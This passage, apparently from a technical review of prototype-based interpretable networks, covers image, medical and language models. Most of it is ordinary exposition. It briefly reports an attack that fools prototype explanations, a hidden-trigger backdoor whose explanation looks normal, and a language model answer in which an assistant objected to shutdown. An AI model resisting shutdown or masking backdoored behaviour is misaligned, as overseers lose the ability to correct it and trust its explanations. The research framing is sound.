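The best of these models recognises birds with 85.7% accuracy by comparing them with car parts. To identify the least auklet, a DeiT-Small version relies most on the similarity between the bird's eye and a headlight, which scores 3.23 out of 4. Other matches pair blue feathers with blue paint.

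This happens because the model computes with vectors, and the pictures only illustrate them. Training on birds had placed the original prototypes at useful points in the hidden space. A patch of a car that lies near one of those points can work almost as well as the original prototype, whatever the patch looks like. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the pictures mean anything, just as the label-free concept bottleneck's accuracy was no evidence for its concept names.

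This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary projection takes its patches from birds of the right species. Anyone who saw the full photographs would also notice the cars. But Baniecki and Biecek warn that the swap is harder to spot when the explanation shows only small patches, and the prototypes from unfamiliar birds would look natural. They add that people shown two patches side by side tend to find a reason why they match. Concept bottlenecks with human labels resist this attack because the labels specify what each variable should detect.

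PIP-Net also resists it because it has no projection stage, but an attacker can train the model to change its answer in response to a hidden trigger while the explanation still looks normal.

### Removing bad prototypes

The pictures can still expose a serious fault, provided that somebody looks at them and can act on what they find. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* by deliberately training a flawed ProtoPNet. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 species, using a different colour for each species, and the model learned to recognise some birds by their squares.

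Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and the prototypes fixed and looks for all the last layers that work almost equally well. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit therefore form an ellipsoid. To remove prototype j, the system looks for a point in the ellipsoid where wⱼ = 0, which takes seconds at most. The other weights shift to compensate. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If the ellipsoid contains no such point, the system reports that the model can't do without the prototype. On images of skin lesions, ignoring such a warning cut accuracy from 70.4% to 57.9%.

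In the user study, 31 people without special training removed an average of 81 prototypes from the spoiled model.

| Method of removal | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 points |
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 points |
| Set the weights to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 points |
| Retrain the network (ProtoPDebug) | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 points |

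People found and fixed a real fault, but it was easy to find because the squares were bright and the instructions told participants to look for them. It would be harder to notice that a model relied on a certain kind of branch.

### Where the evidence came from

The highlighted rectangle around a match may also be in the wrong place. ProtoPNet draws it as if the bottom-right position in the network's last grid described the bottom-right part of the photograph, but in a deep network each position in that grid can depend on the entire image.

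Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, prove with a small example that the assumption can fail. Their example is an image of 3 by 3 pixels with only the top-left pixel on. The first layer moves everything one step down and one step right, and the second does the same while reducing the grid to 2 by 2, so only the bottom-right position is active. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image highlights the bottom-right corner, which was blank, instead of the top-left pixel that caused the response.

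Their alternative, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values to calculate how much each pixel contributes to the distance between the image and a prototype. A pixel's Shapley value averages the effect of adding it to every possible selection of the other pixels. The exact calculation is too slow for photographs, so they approximate it. They also drop the logarithm from the similarity score so that the distances add up to the logit.

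To compare the two kinds of map, Wolf and colleagues took the training photograph behind each prototype, where the distance is zero, and removed the pixels that each map ranked highest. If those pixels made up the prototype, the distance should rise. On the birds, their measure of this rise was 3.72 for ProtoPFaith and 0.0004 for ProtoPNet's own maps. Removing pixels has the usual weakness of occlusion, but that weakness affects both methods, and the gap between them is very large.

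The more accurate maps are less pleasant to read because they usually cover most of the bird and much of the background, rather than a neat box around the head. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the prototypes contain information from most of the image. If so, Donnelly and colleagues' users may not have removed every trace of the coloured squares, because a prototype whose picture shows only a wing could still depend on a square elsewhere in the photograph.

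In the sparrow example, the head prototype still adds exactly 3.93 to the logit, but the bird's head may not be the reason.

### Whether the top few prototypes are enough

With 2,000 prototypes, nobody reads the whole sum, so the software shows only the few with the highest scores. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same short explanation can fit two different answers, using an example with five prototypes and two species of penguin.

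| Prototype | Weight, emperor | Weight, royal | Score in photograph A | Score in photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Logits (emperor, royal)** | | | **47, 115** | **137, 115** |

The royal penguin's beak is the highest-scoring prototype in both photographs, with a score of 8. An explanation that lists only the top prototype is therefore identical for both, even though the model classifies A as a royal penguin and B as an emperor penguin.

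Soria and colleagues call for explanations that guarantee the answer, meaning that any input that fits the explanation must get the same prediction. For photograph A, listing the top two prototypes happens to be enough. If the second-highest score is 3, no remaining score can exceed 3, so "royal" stays at least 14 points ahead. The prototype that completes the explanation, the emperor's neck patch, counts against the answer, but it helps by showing how little evidence there is for the alternative.

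Checking every possible input directly would be very slow. Soria and colleagues use the fact that the distances between the prototypes are known. If a patch is close to one prototype, and a second prototype is far from the first, then the patch must be far from the second as well. For a patch z and prototypes pᵢ and pⱼ, the triangle inequality gives

|d(z, pⱼ) − d(pⱼ, pᵢ)| ≤ d(z, pᵢ) ≤ d(z, pⱼ) + d(pⱼ, pᵢ)

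A few measured distances thus limit many others, and through them the logits. The system adds distances to the explanation until no other answer is possible. The resulting explanation logically guarantees the answer, but it may be longer than anyone wants to read, since a ProtoPNet for CUB has 98,000 distances between patches and prototypes to draw on. The other problems remain, because the guarantee covers only what follows from the scores, not what the pictures mean.

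### The state of the field

Elhadri and colleagues say prototype networks are not yet widely adopted. Their survey covers 53 papers from 2019 to 2025, 42 of which deal with images. Only three mainly analyse existing models, while 45 propose or apply methods. The number of papers rose until 2023 and then fell. One reason they suggest is that the open problems are hard, though their search may also have missed papers that don't cite ProtoPNet. It is unclear how many prototypes a model should have, and researchers have no standard way to evaluate them.

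*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) responds to several of the complaints about prototypes. It starts from DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, and leaves it unchanged. It then learns a dictionary of 1,024 prototypes, also without labels. For each image it selects at most 16 prototypes and assigns every location to exactly one of them, so the regions can't overlap. A wheel can look sporty or old-fashioned, so a separate code records how each region differs from its prototype. A small transformer uses the prototypes, their locations and the codes to rebuild DINOv2's summary of the whole image. A linear classifier then predicts the answer from the rebuilt summary.

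This bottleneck lowers accuracy only slightly. On CUB, DisParQ scored 89.4%, compared with 90.4% for a classifier that uses DINOv2's own summary. A PIP-Net on the same backbone, which did use species labels to learn its prototypes, scored 88.9%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs, DisParQ scored 83.2% and DINOv2 scored 83.4%.

Pardyl and colleagues also asked 120 people to look at a prototype and pick out the matching region among four in a new image. They chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a design that names its concepts using a language model's vocabulary. Guessing would give 25%. DisParQ's prototypes are evidently easier to recognise, but people still missed nearly a third of them. Recognising a part is also easier than predicting what the model will do with it.

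Accuracy falls by 12.2 points without the codes, so they carry a substantial share of the information. DisParQ also lacks ProtoPNet's simple sum, because the transformer sits between the prototypes and the answer. To find out how much a part matters, Pardyl and colleagues remove it, rebuild the summary and measure how far the logit drops. This test is reasonable, but it requires running the model, whereas the reader could find the effect of removing the sparrow's head from the table alone.

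## Prototype networks for mammograms and brain recordings

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a ProtoPNet on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The network classified the edges of breast lesions with high accuracy, but inspecting its prototypes revealed that some of those for spiky edges showed healthy tissue. ProtoPNet's training could not have prevented this, because the loss rewards patches that help predict the class, regardless of what they show.

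The network IAIA-BL ("interpretable AI algorithm for breast lesions") first classifies a lesion's margin, or edge, as circumscribed (sharp), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with thin spikes). It then uses only its scores for these three margin types to estimate the chance of cancer.

### Thirty drawings by a radiologist

A radiologist marked the telling part of the margin on just 30 images. For the other training images, the researchers had only a box around the lesion. IAIA-BL's loss includes a penalty on prototypes that respond in the wrong place. For each image it is

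Σ ‖m ⊙ Sⱼ‖ over prototypes of the image's own margin type + Σ ‖Sⱼ‖ over all other prototypes

where Sⱼ is the map of similarity scores for prototype j. The mask m is 0 at the marked pixels and 1 elsewhere, so multiplying by it leaves only the responses in the wrong place. On a spiculated lesion, a spiculated prototype can therefore match the marked spikes without penalty, but not the tissue around them. A circumscribed prototype incurs a penalty for matching anything in that image.

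IAIA-BL also averages the scores of the nine best-matching patches out of 196, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the highest score. Averaging suits margins because a margin runs around the whole lesion. Barnett and colleagues trained five prototypes for each margin type, then removed four duplicates with almost no loss of accuracy.

### From margin to malignancy

A second layer combines the scores for circumscribed (c), indistinct (i) and spiculated (s) margins:

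M = −16c − 10i + 6s
P(malignant) = σ((M − 155) / 100)

Scores of 6, −4 and −10, for example, give a probability of 6%. The researchers train this layer last and keep everything before it fixed, so the cancer labels can't change what the margin scores mean. Koh and colleagues used the same sequential scheme to train concept bottlenecks on knee X-rays. The margin scores can still leak information, as concept scores did in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments.

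A reader has to follow both layers to find how a prototype affects M, because the three scores depend on the same prototypes. The formula alone seems to count a blurred margin as evidence against cancer, and Barnett and colleagues interpret it that way. At the start of training, however, one extra point of similarity to an indistinct prototype raises i by 1 and lowers c and s by 1, so M changes by −10 + 16 − 6 = 0. A point of similarity to a spiculated prototype adds 32, and a point for a circumscribed one subtracts 12. Training later adjusts the connections between prototypes and scores, so the exact effects will differ.

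The probability alone would rarely change what a doctor does. Doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 2%, so 5% and 95% lead to the same decision. Barnett and colleagues argue that a useful aid therefore has to show its evidence.

### Accuracy and the highlighted region

The dataset had 1,136 images from 484 patients. The researchers excluded images with obscured margins and images of one rare type, which left 516, and used 78 of these for testing. They compared IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, an ordinary network. For VGG-16, they used two post-hoc methods to highlight regions of the image. AUC is again the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

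| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type, AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Malignancy, AUC | 0.84 | – | 0.87 |
| Highlighted pixels inside the lesion box | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Highlighted pixels on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

IAIA-BL matched the ordinary network on margins and scored slightly lower on malignancy. Radiologists who estimated the chance of cancer scored 0.91. Because there were so few test images, the 95% interval for IAIA-BL's malignancy score runs from 0.74 to 0.94, so the design might not reduce performance at all, or might reduce it considerably.

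The last two rows give what Barnett and colleagues call activation precision, the share of the most highlighted 5% of pixels that falls in the right region. The annotations clearly moved the highlights onto the lesion, but it is less certain that they moved the network's evidence there. IAIA-BL enlarges a coarse grid into a map just as ProtoPNet does, and Wolf and colleagues showed that such a map can point to the wrong place. The loss also trains these same maps to stay inside the marks, so a good score is partly to be expected. Blanking out the tissue around the lesion would be a stronger test.

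In one error, IAIA-BL classified a spiculated lesion as circumscribed, and its map highlighted only the smooth part of the margin. That map would give a radiologist who saw the spikes elsewhere a reason to overrule the model, but the paper did not test whether radiologists do so.

### Brain recordings next to earlier ones

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity. Intensive-care units use it to find seizures and seizure-like patterns that can injure the brain. These patterns are hard to classify: two experts agree on average only 52% of the time. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a prototype network for this task in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, a study that included human readers. They trained and tested the network on 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients.

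The ProtoPMed-EEG network compares whole 50-second recordings with 45 prototypes. A backbone turns each recording into a vector of 1,275 numbers, and the network measures the angle between this vector and each prototype. Thirty prototypes represent a single class: seizure, one of four related patterns, or "other". The remaining 15 each represent a mixture of two classes, because many recordings fall between patterns. Every prototype is a real recording that at least 20 experts had labelled.

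The interface shows the nearest prototypes with their scores. For one recording, it gave these figures for the predicted class:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

The third prototype contributed most, although it was the least similar of the three. A doctor who looked only at the waveforms would not have guessed this. The figures also do not show which features made two recordings similar. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician still has to infer how much the network relied on features such as wave height or the distance between peaks.

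The prototype network's average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the ordinary network that supplied its starting weights. The comparison is not quite even, because SPaRCNet is designed to take 10 seconds of EEG and the prototype network takes 50. The preprint, Barnett, Guo and colleagues' *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), also reports that many test recordings came from the same patients. When the researchers resampled patients instead of recordings, the prototype network had the higher AUC in only 77% of the samples. The prototypes probably did not reduce accuracy, but it is doubtful that they improved it. At a second hospital, the network's AUC was 0.85.

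### What the reader study measured

Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI help and once without. The order of the two sessions was random. The researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the cases were clearer than many in practice. In the AI-assisted session, the screen showed the recording beside one similar prototype, along with a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six classes.

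The averages for the two groups below come from the individual scores in the preprint.

| Readers | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five who began without AI | 46% | 73% |
| Three who began with AI | 49% | 69% |
| All eight | 47% | 71% |

Every reader improved, by between 11 and 39 points. The study was small, but gains this large are good evidence that the whole system helps non-experts with clear cases. They don't show that the prototypes helped, because nobody saw the bar chart without a prototype, and a reader could have gained a lot by choosing the tallest bar. Readers also agreed with one another more often with AI (62%, up from 47%), but copying the same prediction would also have this effect.

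Comments from two readers suggest, though only weakly, that the bar chart was what helped. One found it "useful to have the probabilities", while the other said the AI struggled most with finding comparable recordings.

A third condition with only the bar chart would isolate the benefit of the prototypes. The cases that the network gets wrong would be especially useful to examine, since a good explanation should make people less likely to follow a bad prediction. A convincing but irrelevant prototype could make them more likely to follow it.

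Prototypes might also teach people to recognise the patterns. All seven readers who answered a survey felt they had improved after the session with AI. But the three who had AI first scored only 49% without it two weeks later, against 46% for those who had not yet used it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.

### Comparing the left breast with the right

*AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) makes a risk model partly interpretable by comparing each patient's left breast with the right, without storing any earlier cases. It starts from Mirai, a network that uses four mammogram views to predict whether a patient will develop breast cancer within five years. Mirai's backbone extracts features from each view, and a transformer combines them in ways that are hard to follow.

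The idea came from a set of images that showed only one breast. Donnelly and colleagues filled in the missing side with a mirror image, and Mirai rated every patient as low risk. They then mirrored images from complete examinations, and Mirai again gave low ratings, even for patients with lesions that needed attention. These experiments on Mirai itself show that its predictions depend heavily on differences between the breasts.

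AsymMirai keeps Mirai's backbone and replaces the transformer with a few readable steps:

1. Line up the left and right breast in each of the two types of view.
2. Measure how much the backbone's features differ at each location.
3. Find the window, covering 1/25 of the view, with the greatest difference.
4. Average the scores from the two windows to get the risk score.

A doctor can see both windows on the mammogram. The steps after the backbone are simple, but what counts as a difference still depends on features the doctor can't read.

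The simpler model lost some accuracy. These are the AUCs on screening mammograms from one large dataset:

| Cancer within | Patients | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same patients, and the paper's own paired tests show a significant difference for every period. AsymMirai was also trained on data from other patients in this dataset, which, if anything, should have helped it.

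Mirai's and AsymMirai's scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. AsymMirai's windows explain its own scores, and using them to explain a Mirai score would repeat the mistake that Rudin and colleagues criticised in the COMPAS case, that of treating an approximation as if it were the original model.

AsymMirai did much better when its window stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. Among 183 such patients, its three-year AUC was 0.92. In principle, a radiologist could use this stability to judge when to trust the score. However, the researchers appear to have picked the cut-off for "nearly the same place" after seeing where accuracy rose, and the group had few cancers (five among 59 patients for the five-year prediction), so the result needs testing on new data.

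The windows also revealed some false alarms. In one patient, an implant appeared in one view but not in its counterpart. In another, poor positioning had made the breasts look different, and in a third, the window fell on harmless calcium deposits. Mirai correctly gave the patient with implants a low score but rated the other two as high risk, with nothing on the image to show why.

Another fault, a difference in performance between racial groups, doesn't appear in the windows and can be found only by comparing results across many patients. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.73 for White patients and 0.63 for African American patients. Mirai had a similar gap (0.77 and 0.69), and Donnelly and colleagues attribute it to the backbone the two models share, whose training data included few African American patients.

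### Other failures and newer versions

Small medical datasets make ProtoPNet's duplicate prototypes a more serious problem. In *Improving Prototypical Parts Abstraction for Case-Based Reasoning Explanations*, Flores-Araiza, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2024) study images of kidney stones taken inside the urinary tract. They report that ProtoPNet can produce very similar prototypes for different types of stone, which gives a urologist little reason to accept one type over another. They changed the loss to make the prototypes more distinct and measured how much each depends on properties such as colour and texture. Their network classified six types of stone with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the best of eight earlier models.

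Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) review early prototype networks for chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*. They warn that noise and the traces left by JPEG compression can also corrupt similarity scores. Two hospital images might therefore match partly because of how they were saved.

Researchers have continued to develop both designs. *Mammo-FM* (2025) combines AsymMirai's left–right comparison with a newer backbone trained to match mammograms with radiologists' text. It trains the comparison on both cancer outcomes and Mirai's five-year predictions. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2026) introduces ProtoEEG-kNN, which detects the brief abnormal discharges that help doctors diagnose epilepsy.

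IAIA-BL, ProtoPMed-EEG and AsymMirai were all tested on stored images or recordings, so the results don't show whether patients would fare better if doctors used these systems. Experience with earlier software suggests they might not. In the IAIA-BL paper, Barnett and colleagues cite an influential 2015 study, which found that computer-aided detection in mammography had not improved diagnosis despite its widespread use in clinics.

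## PRISM: a language model built from prototypes

PRISM, the language model that Ley and colleagues built from prototypes, needs a different last layer from ProtoPNet's. ProtoPNet chooses among 200 species of bird, while a language model has to choose among about 50,000 tokens at every position in a text. PRISM also uses its prototypes to estimate which training texts made a prediction more likely, which takes a great deal of computation for an ordinary model.

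### Prototypes without a table of words

ProtoPNet's last layer has a weight for every prototype-class pair. In a language model each token is a class, so the same design would need a weight for every prototype-token pair. In *PRISM*, an earlier account of the model, Ley and Adebayo (2025) calculate that 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens would require 100 million weights. The largest PRISM has 16,384 prototypes, which would require about 820 million weights, more than half as many as the whole backbone has.

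PRISM avoids the table by making each prototype the same length as the hidden state. The ordinary last layer, W, can then turn a prototype pᵢ into Wpᵢ, which gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed score. The model stores 1,600 numbers per prototype, or 26 million in all, instead of 50,000 per prototype. In small experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the version with the full table took up to three times as long to reach the same perplexity.

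At each position, PRISM compares the hidden state z with every prototype and keeps the k most similar ones (32 in the largest model):

aᵢ = max(0, cos(z, pᵢ)) for the k most similar prototypes, and 0 for the rest
ẑ = Σ aᵢpᵢ
r = z − ẑ
ℓ = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

Here ẑ is the hidden state rebuilt from the active prototypes, and r is the residual. Activations are never negative, so a prototype contributes only when the context resembles it. An active prototype can still lower a token's logit, because Wpᵢ can contain negative scores.

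Suppose a story continues "it can be fixed with a little", and the hidden state has just three numbers, z = (0.80, 0.48, 0.36). One prototype, (1, 0, 0), stands for stock phrases and another, (0, 1, 0), for practical help. Since z has length 1, its cosines with them are 0.80 and 0.48. The prototypes rebuild (0.80, 0.48, 0) and leave a residual of (0, 0, 0.36). With invented weights in W, the three candidate words get these logits:

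| Part | "bit" | "help" | "glue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases: 0.80 × (5, 1, 0) | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Practical help: 0.48 × (0, 5, 2.5) | 0 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Residual | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| **Logit** | **4.18** | **3.56** | **1.92** |
| **Probability** | **61%** | **33%** | **6%** |
| Probability without "stock phrases" | 5% | 66% | 29% |

The last row holds the residual fixed.

However, the prototypes cancel out of the full sum. Since ẑ + r = z, the logits are Wz, which is what an ordinary last layer would compute. Someone could delete every prototype from a trained PRISM, send z straight to W, and get the same text. The prototypes do affect training, which pulls the hidden states towards them, and they let a user make edits by altering one term of the sum. Gao and colleagues require readable parts to lie on the path of the computation, and PRISM is a borderline case by that standard.

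### Four losses

The training loss is L_CE + λ_REC L_REC + λ_R1 L_R1 + λ_R2 L_R2, where the λs are fixed weights.

| Term | Definition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_CE | Average of −ln P(correct next token) | Predict text well |
| L_REC | Average of ‖z − ẑ‖² | Keep the residual small |
| L_R1 | Minus the average, over prototypes, of the highest activation at any position in the batch | Keep each prototype near a real hidden state |
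| L_R2 | Minus the average, over positions, of the highest activation of any prototype | Keep each hidden state near a prototype |

The last two terms serve the same purpose as the two distance terms in the 2017 network for handwritten digits. On TinyStories, adding them raised the prediction loss only slightly, from 1.244 to 1.251, while the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state rose from 0.18 to 0.99. The prototypes also became easier to interpret. In a story about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the two terms, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with them.

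PRISM has no equivalent of ProtoPNet's projection onto real patches. A context in the training data has only one recorded next word, but many others could have followed, so Ley and colleagues treat each prototype as the centre of a neighbourhood of similar contexts and don't set it equal to any single example. (The term has another meaning in Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, where prototypes are learned channels for passing information and have no tie to examples.)

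Training the backbone and the prototypes together also matters. When Ley and colleagues attached prototypes to a finished model and trained only the last stages, the similarity to real hidden states reached at most 0.47. This is some of the better evidence that adding the structure later doesn't achieve everything that building it in does.

A TinyStories model had a perplexity of 3.5 when intact, 6.6 with the residual removed and about 11,000 with the prototypes removed. The prototypes clearly contribute most to its predictions, but they can't fully explain a model whose perplexity nearly doubles without the residual. Raising k from 16 to 64 made the residual less important, but it also meant four times as many prototypes to read.

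The language model Claude Sonnet 4 named each prototype based on the tokens it favours and the contexts that activate it. One responds to "San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". Another follows "1 trillion" with "dollars" or "euros". Ley and Adebayo found that a little more than half of the prototypes deal with word fragments or grammatical structure, so much of an explanation may be about what kind of word comes next rather than why a particular claim appeared.

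Exact sums don't guarantee faithful explanations either. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues found in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* that the explanations of earlier prototype-based text models did not accurately reflect the models' reasoning.

### What an influence function estimates

An influence function estimates how a model would have changed if its training data had contained one more copy of an example, or one fewer. Retraining would answer this directly, but nobody can retrain a large model once for every training text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use the formula

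influence = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

where ∇L describes how the loss on the training example changes with each weight, and ∇f does the same for the output in question. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It records how firmly the rest of the data hold the weights in place.

A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, fitted to ten numbers whose average is 5. Minimising the average of ½(θ − x)² over those numbers sets the weight to 5. If someone adds the number 16, the influence function predicts, without refitting, that the weight will rise by (16 − 5)/10 = 1.1. The new average is 66/11 = 6, a rise of 1.0, so the estimate is close.

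H has a row and a column for every weight, so a language model with 1.6 billion weights has a matrix with 1.6 billion rows. Grosse and colleagues made the method feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes it with much smaller matrices. But they still needed ∇L for every candidate text, and computing that for a whole training corpus takes as much computation as training the model did. Without shortcuts, this computation has to be repeated for every question.

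One shortcut is to consider only texts that share words with the question. Grosse and colleagues warn that this misses some of the most interesting cases. When their largest model produced an answer in which an assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential texts shared few words with it. These texts included a scene with the computer Hal from a science-fiction novel and a story of someone struggling to survive in a desert. Instead of using the shortcut, the researchers preferred to handle many questions together in one pass over the texts.

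The estimates are open to doubt because the formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, and training for large networks usually stops well short of that. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores more narrowly, as estimates of how the model would shift to fit an example better while staying close to its present weights and outputs.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such scores find the right texts. They trained small models with and without sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and checked which patterns and facts the models had learned from those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. In Yu and colleagues' tests with invented functions, EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when a single document taught each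 fact, and 45% when fifty did. Researchers can check attributions by retraining on a small scale, though the checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

### Attribution from stored records

PRISM makes the problem smaller by asking only how a training example would move the prototypes. At any position in the training text, only the k active prototypes have a nonzero gradient. Ley and colleagues therefore go through the training text once and store a short record for each position, with the active prototypes, their activations, the token that followed, and a summary of what the prototypes alone predicted. To explain a new output, the system computes

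u = H⁻¹∇L_query

once, with H and the gradient now restricted to the prototypes. It then scores each training position by combining u with the few prototypes in that position's record. No training text has to pass through the model again.

H is also simpler here. It has a separate block for each prototype, and its other entries depend on how often two prototypes are active together. Without the clustering losses, the most active 5% of prototypes accounted for 95% of this joint activity, and strong clustering reduced that share to 65%. When prototypes overlap less, the system can drop their interactions and keep a single number for each, which makes H trivial to invert.

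Ley and colleagues tested this on a model with 124 million parameters trained on TinyStories, using five prompts. On the same graphics processor, scoring from stored records was 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC. Almost all of the gain came from the records, since the prototype calculation without them was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC.

The fast version kept roughly 80% of the training sequences that PRISM's full calculation ranked in the top 5%. This figure measures how much the shortcut loses, not whether the ranking is right. Ley and colleagues also found substantial overlap with EK-FAC's rankings, though both methods could be wrong where they agree. The researchers treat EK-FAC as a strong reference rather than ground truth, which seems right given its record in Yu and colleagues' tests.

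PRISM's scores also measure less than most people would want to know, because they hold the backbone and the residual fixed. If a training text helped the backbone learn to recognise a topic, its score doesn't include that contribution. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that real retraining could change which prototypes become active, and they list retraining studies as an important next step. Until someone does those studies, the scores are best treated as a fast way to find candidate training texts.

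They are still an improvement on the first version, in which Ley and Adebayo traced an output by listing the training contexts closest to each active prototype. As with deep k-nearest neighbours, this shows similarity, not influence. Post-hoc methods are also getting faster. *STRIDE* (2026) reports a speed-up of more than ten times over the best earlier method on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, so a comparison with EK-FAC, a 2023 method, may overstate PRISM's advantage.

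### How much accuracy PRISM keeps

Ley and colleagues trained ordinary models as baselines, with the same backbones, data and training schedule as the PRISM models. They used two collections of web text, FineWeb-Edu and a version of Nemotron-CC with added code and scientific writing. The averages cover seven multiple-choice tests, and every model in this table was trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Corpus | Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Test average, ordinary | Test average, PRISM |
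|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |

The model in the fourth row differs from the others in its prototype settings as well as its size, so size alone may not explain why the gap to the baseline seems to disappear. The three smaller models have 8,192 prototypes with up to 256 active at once, while the 1.6B model has 16,384 with at most 32 active, and smaller weights on the clustering losses. Ley and colleagues describe it as a later, stronger run. Ley and Adebayo report that an earlier PRISM of the same size had a perplexity of about 17.1 against the same baseline. Better settings therefore explain a good part of the improvement,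 and on Nemotron-CC a model of this size was still 2.35 points behind.

The test averages depend heavily on a few noisy tests. At 760M, more than half of PRISM's deficit in the average comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it scored 53.2% and the ordinary model 62.2%. Perplexity is a steadier measure, and PRISM's was 5% to 15% higher than the ordinary model's in every row.

More training slowly closed the gap on Nemotron-CC. PRISM's average was 46.74 after 20 billion tokens, 49.09 after 30 billion and 49.75 after 50 billion, when its perplexity was 15.26. The ordinary model had averaged 49.67 after training on 10 billion tokens, so PRISM needed five times as much text to match it.

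The computing overhead is small by comparison. At 1.6B parameters, the prototypes increase the parameter count by 1.7% and reduce training speed by 2.7%.

### Suppressing and correcting prototypes

Because each prototype adds its own term to the logits, a user can turn it down while the model writes. Ley and colleagues tried this with sexual content. A keyword search picked out 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, and the system then added

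Δℓ = −5 Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

to the logits at every step, with the sum running over those 86. Another language model rated 50,000 pairs of texts, written with and without this change. The average score for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. Writing quality hardly moved, from 1.010 to 1.003, although a score of 1 already means awkward or repetitive text.

A factor of −1 would cancel an active prototype's contribution, so −5 goes well past that and pushes the model away from anything the prototype favours. The result shows that prototypes can be used to steer the model effectively, but not what the model would have written had it never seen the training texts behind them. The keyword search also caught harmless material. One of the 86 prototypes favours "woman", "girl" and "transgender", and suppressing it could discourage ordinary writing about gender. At a factor of −20,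 sexual content almost vanished but the writing became much worse.

To correct wrong answers, Ley and colleagues froze the 1.6B model and trained a small linear controller for each of four multiple-choice tests. Each controller adjusts the score of each answer according to which prototypes are active. In one example, the model had answered "white light" when asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb. The controller turned down a prototype for colours and turned up others for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". A person can follow this correction and look up training contexts for each prototype involved, but those contexts only illustrate the prototypes and were not used to choose the new answer.

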